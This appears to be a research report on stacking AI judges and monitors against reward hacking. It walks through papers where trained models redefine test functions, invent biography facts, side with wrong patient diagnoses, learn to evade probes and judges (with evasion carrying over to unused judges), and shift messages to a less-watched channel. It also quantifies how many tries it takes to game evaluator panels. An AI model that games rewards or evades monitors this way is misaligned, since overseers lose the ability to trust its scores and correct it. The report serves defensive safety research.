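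With only seventeen failures, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The gap also depends on the method. An earlier version of the analysis calculated the correlations in an unsuitable way and gave a 32-fold gap. A simpler version of the corrected analysis, which uses only the average correlation, gave a gap of about 2.5-fold for all 67 models. That gap shrank steadily for smaller groups and disappeared for pairs, so a stack of three or four similar layers would probably show a smaller gap than Chen's headline figure.

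The form of the question also affects how often all the models fail together. At least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but in a group that large choosing from a few options, somebody is likely to be right by luck. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions.

Chen's figures are for solving problems, but a defence needs judges that reject bad work. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a fabricated solution. But when judges can only accept or reject, a large panel may contain a rejection made by chance, which would disappear if the agent resubmitted the same work.

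### Accidental mistakes and deliberate attacks

The average correlation mixes two kinds of error. Judges can reject honest work, which wastes effort, or accept an exploit, which is the only one of the two errors that makes them fail as a defence. A panel whose members reject different pieces of honest work could have a low average correlation and still accept the same exploits. *JuryProbe* (2026) focuses on the more dangerous error and studies when panels wrongly accept the same corrupted factual claims.

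Kohli's, Kim's and Chen's measurements also leave out deliberate attacks, because the items came from existing collections and nobody was trying to fool the panels. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on 29 of 1,000 items, so someone picking items at random would find such a case about once in 34 tries. An attacker could do much better by working out what those items have in common. The most common error, in about half of the cases where all nine judges were wrong, was to see a contradiction where there was none, although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of the dataset. An attacker who wanted that verdict could write more sentences of the same kind, and neither the effective number nor the joint failure rate on the original items measures how often the panel would misjudge them.

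## How much more search does it take to game several evaluators at once?

An attacker can search for an output that fools a panel of evaluators without working out what their mistakes have in common. It produces many outputs, has every evaluator score them, and keeps the one with the highest average score. This is best-of-K selection, where K is the search budget, the number of candidates the attacker can try. Developers often do the same thing when they sample several answers from a model and show the user the one that a reward model rates highest. Even though nobody is trying to cheat, this favours answers that the reward model overrates.

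If ten summaries of an article are equally good, their scores differ only because of the evaluators' errors, and the summary with the error most in its favour wins. That error will usually be larger among a hundred summaries. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, even if the evaluators' scores are right on average.

### Shared and private errors

How fast this inflation grows depends on how much error is left after averaging. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each score as the sum of the answer's real quality, an offset that the judge applies to every answer to the same question, and an error that varies from answer to answer. The attacker can exploit only the varying error, because the offset shifts every answer's score equally and doesn't change which one wins.

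That error has a shared part, c, which is the same for all J judges, and a private part, u, which differs from judge to judge. All the judges might give too much credit for confident wording, for example, while only one overrates bullet points. Averaging shrinks the private part but leaves the shared part intact, so the variance of the error in the average score is

v = Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a shared part with variance ρ and a private part with variance 1 − ρ. The variance of the judges' average error, v, is 1 for one judge and 0.25 for four independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625 for four judges and can't fall below 0.5 however many are added. In each case, v equals a single judge's variance divided by the effective number of judges. Judges disagree only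 because of their private errors, so close agreement doesn't show that v is small.

### A limit on inflation

Afrin and Shihab prove that, leaving the offset aside, the winner's score exceeds its real quality on average by at most

√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof takes five steps.

1. The winner's inflation can't exceed the largest of the K candidates' errors.
2. For any positive number λ, exp(λ × the largest error) is no more than the sum of exp(λ × error) over all the candidates, because the largest error is one of them.
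3. Afrin and Shihab assume that the average of exp(λ × error) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for each candidate. Normally distributed errors with variance v meet this condition exactly. For other distributions, it rules out large errors that are much more common than a normal curve allows. The sum in step 2 is then at most K × exp(λ²v/2) on average.
4. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ therefore shows that the largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2 on average.
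5. This holds for every λ, and the expression is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives √(2v log K).

The candidates don't have to be independent of one another. By a similar argument, the winner's real quality is on average at most twice this amount below the best candidate's.

With 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for one judge, 2.08 for four judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.32 for four independent judges. For any number of candidates, four judges with that correlation lower the limit by about a fifth, and four independent judges lower it by half. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 10,000 only doubles the limit.

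### What a given amount of inflation costs

An attacker often needs a particular amount of inflation, such as enough to lift a bad answer above a good one. Setting the limit equal to the required inflation, t, and solving for K gives

K ≈ exp(t² / 2v).

This inversion is an illustration that assumes Gaussian (normally distributed) errors, not a result from Afrin and Shihab's paper. The table gives the number of tries for t = 2, or two standard deviations of a single judge's error.

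| Judges | Independent | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 55 | 25 | 14 |
| 4 | 2,980 | 97 | 25 |
| 8 | 8.9 million | 336 | 35 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 2,980 | 55 |

Each independent judge multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs, just as each independent layer did. Gaming one judge takes 7.39 tries, and gaming four takes 7.39 to the fourth power, or about 2,980. When the average of four independent errors reaches 2, it is most likely because all four are near 2, so the attacker needs four unlikely events at once. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, gaming four judges takes only about three times as many tries as gaming one, and adding more judges can never raise the number above 55.

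A small amount of inflation takes few tries, even against a good panel. For t = 1, the formula gives about 7 tries against four independent judges and 2 against four correlated ones. A panel is therefore much less effective against an attacker that needs only a slight advantage, perhaps from padding an answer, than against one that needs a bad answer to look excellent.

√(2v log K) is an upper bound on the expected inflation from a search, so the table shows the minimum number of tries needed. If the errors are exactly normal and the candidates equally good, an average inflation of 2 takes about 27 tries against one judge, 106 against four correlated judges and 18,500 against four independent ones. These numbers are higher than those in the table, but correlation still removes most of the benefit of using four judges.

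Gaming the judges can also take far fewer tries than the formula predicts, because a rare shared flaw hardly affects the variance. Suppose four judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, but one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes all four overrate it by 5 points. The phrase raises v only from 0.25 to about 0.275. At that variance, the formula predicts that inflating the score by 5 points would take more than 10¹⁹ tries, but an attacker would find the phrase in about a thousand. The assumption in step 3 excludes such flaws, but measuring how the judges' errors vary together can't show that there are none.

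The limit can also fail when the attacker learns from earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt, but only if, given everything the attacker has seen, the judges' errors still average zero and large errors are still as rare. If an attacker notices that confident wording scores well, it will write more confidently, and the judges will then overrate its next answers on average. Training repeats this over many rounds, so Afrin and Shihab don't apply their guarantee to it.

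### Simulated and real judges

Afrin and Shihab checked the mathematics on simulated judges with normally distributed errors. They tried 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search budget, with 50,000 simulated questions for each. The average largest error never exceeded 79 percent of the limit, and the winner's inflation never exceeded 56 percent.

The winner's inflation is lower because part of its lead usually comes from real quality. In the simulation, real quality had a variance of 1, so errors with variance v account for v / (1 + v) of the winner's lead. That is half the lead with one judge, 38 percent with four judges at a correlation of 0.5, and 20 percent with four independent judges. If an attacker's candidates are all equally bad, the winner's entire lead comes from errors.

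They then tested real reward models on answers from two small language models, choosing the best of 32 answers to each of 200 questions. A separate reward model stood in for the answers' real quality. The table compares one judge with a panel of four. All figures except the effective number are in standardised score units.

| | One judge | Four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 1 | About 1.5 |
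| Inflation, answers from SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Quality lost, answers from SmolLM2 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Inflation, answers from Qwen2.5 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Quality lost, answers from Qwen2.5 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The panel reduced inflation by a third for one model and almost half for the other, but the quality of the chosen answers improved much less, so the drop in inflation alone overstates the benefit. Two of the four judges came from the same family, which may partly explain the low effective number. The real effective number may be higher, because the stand-in for quality also makes mistakes, each of which looks like an error that all the judges share. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having more judges from the effect of having different ones.

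A second experiment avoided that problem by testing all 31 possible panels from five judges on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Their scores were also less inflated. But the model that wrote the answers was right only 3 percent of the time, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

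### Reward models with separate pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting values and the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each one on labelled data into five reward models, changing only the seed, and repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. This let them compare groups of five reward models that were pretrained separately with groups that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

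For a given task, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with separate pretraining picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining also tended to overrate the summary it picked, while models with separate pretraining gave that summary much lower scores.

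The groups with separate pretraining therefore shared less error and gave better results. In one summarisation test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3 percent with groups that differed only in fine-tuning and 90 percent with groups that had separate pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues also used the groups as rewards in reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-K selection does. In many runs, the larger reward model's scores started to fall while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with separately pretrained groups. An AI judge not trained on the preference data detected more of this decline than the larger reward model, probably because the larger model was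 trained on the same data as the models it was used to check.

Even the groups with separate pretraining shared some flaws. When they rewarded helpfulness, about half of the trained model's answers became lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the model towards outputs unlike any in the reward models' data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

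### Averaging or taking the lowest score

If the lowest score counts, an exploit has to fool every judge, but honest answers also score lower because at least one judge usually underrates them. If four judges have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the lowest of the four errors has a variance of about 0.49, compared with 0.25 for their average. Averaging therefore leaves the attacker less random error to use.

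Taking the judges' minimum score works better than averaging their scores when an exploit badly fools only one judge. If one of four otherwise accurate judges overrates an answer by 8 points, the average rises by 2 and the minimum doesn't rise. If all four overrate it by 2, both rise by 2.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either rule. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment with five judges, 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. The average picked a correct answer on 12 of these, the minimum on 13 and the best single judge on 9, differences far too small to rank the rules. Averaging inflated the winning score less than taking the minimum did. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small. Using artificial labels, Coste and colleagues had earlier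 found that cautious rules substantially reduced gaming, especially when the labels were noisy. This fits the arithmetic if noisy labels cause individual reward models to make large mistakes that the others don't share.

### When training continues

An experiment shows that a group of evaluators may help little once training has gone on long enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a model according to the probability that an evaluator would say yes to a general question such as "Is the answer correct?", which requires no answer key. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and used the same model as the evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90, nearly the same as with rewards based on the correct answers.

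When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started to write formulaic solutions, repeating the final answer or calling it the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator approved them even when they were wrong.

Rentschler and Roberts then added three fixed evaluators from other developers and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that all four gave for an answer being correct. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the model found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging logarithms gives low probabilities more weight than an ordinary average does. If three evaluators give 99 percent and the fourth gives 1 percent, the ordinary average is 75 percent, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 31 percent. The evaluators that didn't accept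 the templates therefore probably didn't give them very low probabilities.

Giving the evaluator outside information, in the form of correct answers, worked much better than adding three evaluators. When the model evaluated its own answers, including the correct answer in 10 percent of the evaluation prompts kept accuracy stable, and including it in 1 percent caused only a slight decline. Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. These results come from one small model and one kind of problem.

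### A stronger evaluator

Instead of adding evaluators, a developer can spend the same money on one better evaluator. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong verifier in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts a good answer should mention. An AI verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and its verdicts determined the reward. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

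At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures probably understate the problem, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three reference models rejected it. With the weak verifier, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score was still improving at the end with the strong verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

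The strong verifier gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits, but it made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions. Both verifiers credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed that something unstated was present, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A developer who stacked them should expect their weaknesses to overlap, although the two may not have failed on the same answers.

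A better verifier also can't fix flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to answers from the original model. They chose the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4 percent without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on whether it avoided faults or made true claims.

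In Afrin and Shihab's terms, the rubric is a source of shared error. The reference models come from three companies, but they overrated the same answers because they were all given the same incomplete rubric. The same models also produced the preferences without the rubric, so those could have faults too. Either way, averaging more judges would not reveal what the rubric left out.

### Useful delay or a hidden flaw

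Panels of evaluators are most useful when the search is small. If a developer shows users the best of eight answers, a rare shared exploit is unlikely to appear among them, so a moderately diverse panel mainly has to reduce ordinary score inflation. In a long training run, even the 2,980 tries it takes to game four independent judges would delay the first success only briefly.

A longer delay can still be valuable if the developer stops training before the exploit takes over, but the evaluators' own scores may not show when that is about to happen. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward was at or near its highest at the end, even when the reference panel's scores had peaked much earlier. They propose instead having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the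 model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the reference panel's peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop without a panel of expensive judges.

The clearest support for the argument that groups hide a shared flaw comes from a study of a different kind of error, the rejection of correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. Their strict AI judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The training questions included only twelve such capitals that the model answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of them. A Llama model trained with that judge then refused to name 98 percent of the former capitals it had known,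 on questions that were not in its training data.

Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five hardly helped. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models stopped giving 85 to 95 percent of the capitals. In a comparison of four judges from different laboratories, 76 to 88 percent of the correct answers that any one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three. The models' overall accuracy and their rate of saying "I don't know" looked the same as under a judge that rejected answers at random and led to as many refusals. The loss was visible only in questions about capitals.

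These models were not gaming anything, and their judges were too harsh rather than too generous. But the votes failed for the same reason that averaged scores do, and training spread a mistake about a dozen answers to a whole category. A group of evaluators can make such mistakes harder to notice, because a developer may take a smooth reward or a clear majority as confirmation. If the developer has even a few hundred questions with trusted answers, a group can delay failure while hiding less of it. Without those questions, the extra evaluators may mainly increase the developer's confidence in a score that is already wrong.

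## What happens to the defences when a model is trained against them?

A developer can use a monitor to shape training as well as to raise an alarm. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty whenever the monitor flags an answer:

reward = task reward − penalty × flag,

where the flag is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise. The model can earn more by giving up gaming, or it can keep gaming and change whatever the monitor reacts to. Training may reinforce either change, since both raise the reward. An attacker that only picks the best of many candidates leaves the model as it was, but here each successful evasion makes the next one more likely.

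Most monitors rely partly on features that merely tend to accompany gaming, a weakness that training can exploit. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector that reads a model's internal state. In one example that the researchers examined closely, the detector mostly tracked whether an answer was true. But it also reacted to incidental features, and the researchers could mislead it with an answer they wrote by hand.

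### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied when a penalty teaches evasion in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on three tasks and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Each task has a loophole, which the model found in ordinary training without prompts or examples encouraging it to do so.

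- Coding: the model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. It can game the task by defining its own version of the testing function, which replaces the real one.
- Medical chat: an answer earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's, and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with a diagnosis the patient has suggested. The model games this by going along with wrong suggestions.
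- Biographies: the reward depends on the number of factual claims, the share that are true and the quality of the writing, with double weight on the number. The model games it by inventing facts.

The experiments used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The other was an AI judge, usually Qwen3 235B, which read the finished answer. In the coding task, the probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception, and the judge had a general description of gaming that didn't mention the loophole.

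Most coding runs still ended in gaming when the penalty was as large as the reward for passing the tests. The trained models solved slightly more problems than the original model when the monitor was a judge, and slightly fewer when it was a probe. Models trained without the loophole did far better than either.

### Errors that a model can learn

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing a fixed share of them at random. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than the real ones, even though the judge had been right on 86 percent of examples before training and the probe on 76 percent. Random errors leave no pattern to learn, because an answer that got past the simulated monitor once is no more likely to get past it again.

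The payoffs explain why the 90 percent monitor worked. An answer that games the tests earns 3.5 points, less a 3-point penalty nine times out of ten, so on average it is worth

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When gaming began to spread, the model solved about 35 percent of problems honestly. If the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, an honest attempt is worth about

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

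Honest work therefore earns more reward. The first row of the table shows this comparison, and the other rows repeat the calculation for the weaker simulated monitor and for the real monitors' error rates before training.

| Monitor | Gaming caught | Honest work flagged | Value of gaming | Value of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
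| AI judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Some of the real monitors' failure can be explained without evasion. The probe missed about half of the gamed answers from the start, so gaming already earned much more reward than honest work. Under the judge, gaming and honest work initially earned almost the same reward. This was a better starting point than the 70 percent monitor had, but the judge did no better in training. It probably lost this advantage because the model could learn to trigger the judge's errors repeatedly.

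The model learned to evade the two monitors in different ways. When it was trained against the judge, its gamed answers more often included text that made them look innocent. An explanation followed the code in 29 percent of gamed answers, compared with 5 percent in unmonitored training. But such features were only very weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, and the judge made fewer mistakes when an introduction came before the code. Extra explanation can therefore account for only a small part of the evasion.

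When trained against the probe, the model first settled on gamed answers that the probe already misread. Later its activations changed too. Wong and colleagues measured this change by having the probe score each answer twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from the original model's. The scores fell most at the layer the probe was reading and somewhat at a nearby layer, but not at the others they checked.

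The activations can change even if the model never games anything. In one run, a very sensitive probe at first flagged about 60 percent of answers, all of them wrongly. By the end it flagged almost none, and the model had still not gamed the task. But on a separate set of gamed answers, the share the probe caught fell from 89 percent before the run to 48 percent after it. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would have seen a complete success and missed that the monitor had become much less able to detect later gaming.

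### Evasion that works on other judges

The most important result for layered defences comes from judges that had no part in the training. Wong and colleagues had three such judges assess the answers from the first three runs in which Qwen3 235B had supplied the penalty.

| Judge | Role in training | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Supplied the penalty | 43% | – |
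| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | None | 30% | 12–48% |

The three judges not used in training lost 70 to 79 percent as much accuracy as the judge the model trained against. Some of that loss could have come from gamed answers becoming more common, because judges miss gaming more often than they wrongly flag honest work. That can't explain much of the loss for Kimi K2.5, which caught 87 percent of gamed answers before training, close to its overall accuracy of 92 percent.

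Transfer of this kind undermines the independence assumption, even for judges whose errors were independent when the developer measured them. Suppose two judges each independently miss 15 percent of gamed answers, so 2.25 percent get past both. If training raised only the first judge's miss rate by 43 percentage points, to 58 percent, 8.7 percent would get past both. If it also raised the second's by 32 points, to 47 percent, 27 percent would get past both even if their misses were still independent, and 47 percent would if the first judge missed everything that the second did.

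The usual precaution of hiding which layer rejected an answer would not have prevented this, because the model received no feedback from the other three judges. A developer who holds one judge back from training to check the others can also be falsely reassured, since the model may have learned to get past that judge too.

The evidence is still thin. The intervals are wide, and the three falls all come from the same three runs, so they aren't independent confirmation of one another. Wong and colleagues warn that the transfer may be an artefact of judges that were too weak or of how they prompted the judges. All four judges used the same prompt, which could have given them a shared blind spot. Wong and colleagues also didn't train a model against all four judges at once. Together, the judges might resist gaming for longer, because one could still penalise an answer that got past another.

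The result also does not show that evasion carries over to other kinds of defence, because the judges all read the same text. In the date-conversion example, a reassuring comment might get past a second judge, but it would not affect a program that checks whether the test files have changed.

### Judges that hold up better

A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted its value during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy on the initial examples, and both caught 67 percent of gamed answers. Yet models trained against GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

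Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, also found that larger judges resisted better when the judge supplied the whole reward. Wang trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics. Between the start of training and late in training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 45 to 99 percent for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 16 to 47 percent for a judge of the same family with 7 billion. But size alone was not enough, since two judges from other developers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended up accepting 89 and 76 percent of wrong answers.

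Most wrong answers in Wang's study were fluent solutions with a small mistake. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which only the final addition was wrong. Training may therefore defeat a judge just by favouring the ordinary mistakes that the judge misses, without any bizarre trick.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A developer can discard flagged answers and train the model on the rest, which reveals less about the monitor than penalising them does. Training compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the monitor flags only one of two equally bad answers, penalising it moves the model towards the other, whereas discarding it removes that comparison. The model can still learn from gamed answers that the monitor misses, because those keep their full reward.

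The coding experiments fit this account. When Wong and colleagues discarded the answers that the probe flagged, the model's activations did not shift to avoid the probe, but gaming still spread through answers that the probe had misclassified from the start. Discarding the answers that the judge flagged gave no benefit.

Discarding gamed answers from training failed in four of ten runs, even with perfect labels. The labels counted an answer as gamed only if it replaced the tests and didn't solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem therefore stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing tests. The discarded answers carried no penalty, so nothing taught the model to avoid producing them.

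The strength of a penalty involves a similar trade-off. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor flagged answers, and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the monitor's suspicion score. They measured strength as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward early in training, before any gaming appeared.

Stronger penalties correlated with much less gaming (−0.65) and, more weakly, with somewhat larger shifts in activations to avoid the probe (0.24 in magnitude). Under the weakest penalties, the model gamed the task without hiding it, because incurring an occasional penalty was easier than learning to hide.

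Under the strongest penalties, the model could learn mainly to avoid being penalised by the monitor. When the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40 percent of runs collapsed into useless output. For instance, a program that only returned its input earned the half point for compiling and drew hardly any penalty, while a serious but wrong attempt could lose more than it gained. The researchers count this collapse as a way of gaming the monitor. Collapse was rare overall, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 training runs, and two of those 12 used a different reward for partly correct code.

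### Easier problems

Making honest work more rewarding can reduce gaming without revealing anything about the monitor. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of coding problems, of which the untrained model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in gaming, but only 60 percent of runs on the easiest set did. In those runs, gaming took an average of 70 more training steps to take hold. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set barely changed the result, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some gaming, not just delayed it.

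The scoring under the 90 percent monitor may be one reason. An honest attempt is worth 0.8 points at a 20 percent success rate, the same as gaming, and 1.67 points at 49 percent. But this can't explain the unmonitored runs, where a gamed answer always earned full marks and an honest one often failed.

A second reason lies in how training compares answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the weight that an update puts on a rewarded answer in a group of eight as

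√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of the group that earns the reward. If only one answer in eight succeeds, its weight is about 2.5. If six succeed, each has a weight of about 0.5. An exploit on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem it is one success among many.

Their experiments support this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against several AI judges, using hard problems, which it initially solved 17 percent of the time, and easy ones, which it initially solved 76 percent of the time. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

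### Redesigned monitors

Wong and colleagues then applied the lessons from the coding task to the other two tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe, discarding the answers the probe flagged. The table shows how much each monitor reduced gaming compared with unmonitored training.

| Task | Monitor | Basic version | Redesigned version |
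|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both redesigned monitors reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge had no measurable effect on it. However, the probe's new setting flagged 48 percent of honest answers in a separate test. Discarding that many good answers may be acceptable in a small experiment but wasteful in a large one.

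The redesigned judge also stopped the gaming of biographies, but the model improved less than it did in training without the loophole. Its share of true claims rose from 23 percent before training to 32 percent, compared with 49 percent without the loophole. The probe did much worse than the judge. It caught 68 percent of gamed biographies in a test set but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as gaming spread. Easier problems and discarding made the probe slightly less effective on this task, so the same changes won't suit every monitor.

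### Moving to another route

A monitor can remain accurate and still fail because the behaviour shifts to something the monitor rarely checks. In a simple example, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one of a judge's known flaws, and in all four runs where they did so, the model exploited a different one.

A model usually first exploited the flaw that gave it the most rewarded attempts. The rate of rewarded attempts is how often the model produced an exploit multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In the main experiment, this product identified the first exploit in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6. Blocking one exploit therefore leaves the model to find the next most productive one. The researchers had planted the exploits in the model's earlier training because it hardly ever produced them naturally, so the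 experiment shows which exploits training favours but not how soon an ordinary model would find them.

*Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (Liu and Xia, 2026) tested displacement directly with two small neural networks. A sender sees one of four targets and sends a message to a receiver, which has to name the target. Both score a point if the receiver is right. The sender can use a public route, which has no penalty and delivers 98 percent of messages, or a shadow route, which has a penalty of 0.08 points and delivers only 84 percent.

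After the pair had learned to communicate, the researchers introduced monitoring. A simple monitor inspected 90 percent of messages on the public route and 5 percent on the shadow route, with a charge of 0.8 points for each inspection. Ignoring lucky guesses, the average value of each route was then about

public: 0.98 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.26

shadow: 0.84 − 0.08 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The networks changed routes, as these payoffs would suggest. They also did so with a more sophisticated monitor that learned to read the messages and penalised the pair only when it identified the target. Without monitoring, the shadow route carried 14 percent of messages. When the learning monitor was concentrated on the public route, the shadow route carried 84 percent in one batch of 20 runs and 71 percent in another. The receiver was still correct about 91 percent of the time, so the networks were still communicating.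 The monitor could read about 90 percent of the messages it inspected, so the networks had avoided inspection without learning to defeat it.

When the monitor covered both routes equally, most of the displacement disappeared, but the communication continued and the receiver was right 98 percent of the time. Monitoring both routes was not enough to make silence the better choice. A penalty of 1.1 points per message worked better, stopping communication in 18 of 20 pairs, though the other two still sent messages about half of the time. Penalising correct answers taught the pair to answer wrongly on purpose.

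A layered defence against gaming could fail in the same way. If a developer penalises agents for looking up hidden tests on the machine, a fall in those attempts may mean that the agents now look for the answers online. The analogy is limited because Liu and Xia built both routes into the game, so the networks did not have to discover a new one. The networks also never developed a code that the monitor couldn't read.

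### What carries over to larger models

The coding, medical and biography results all come from one four-billion-parameter model, on tasks with a known loophole and reliable labels. Gaming in commercial training is likely to be more varied and harder to recognise. The model also answered without writing out its reasoning first, so the study doesn't show what happens to monitors that read a model's reasoning.

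A larger model might evade in more sophisticated ways, and Wong and colleagues suggest that probes for it may also be harder to train. But a more capable model solves more problems honestly, which reduced gaming in their experiments. The figures of 30 to 34 percent for transferred evasion are therefore a poor forecast for any other model, and it's unclear whether they would be too high or too low.

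Studies by Wang and by Lyu and colleagues also found that training exploits errors a judge already has, but their models were even smaller and came from the same Qwen family. The agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had used unrelated models.

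## How can a developer choose layers and test whether they add cost?

Multiplying separately measured miss rates assumes that the layers are independent. A better test is to run every layer on the same exploit attempts, including those an earlier layer has already rejected, and count how often later layers miss what earlier ones missed.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 attempts in the date-conversion example. Judged on all the attempts, the three layers look equally good.

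| Layer | Misses among all 1,000 | Attempts that got past earlier layers | Misses among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI judge | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Monitor | 100 | 40 | 30 |

Thirty attempts get past all three layers, but multiplying the miss rates predicts one. The monitor stops only a quarter of the attempts that reach it, so adding it raises the average number of attempts per success from 25 to 33. An independent monitor with the same overall miss rate would have raised it to 250.

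These figures depend on the order of the layers, because an exploit that several layers would stop is counted only for the first. To avoid this, the developer can count the exploits each layer stops that no other layer does, which is how many more would get through if that layer were removed. For the monitor, that number is ten. Two nearly identical layers may both score zero even though removing both would be a mistake, so it's worth checking pairs as well.

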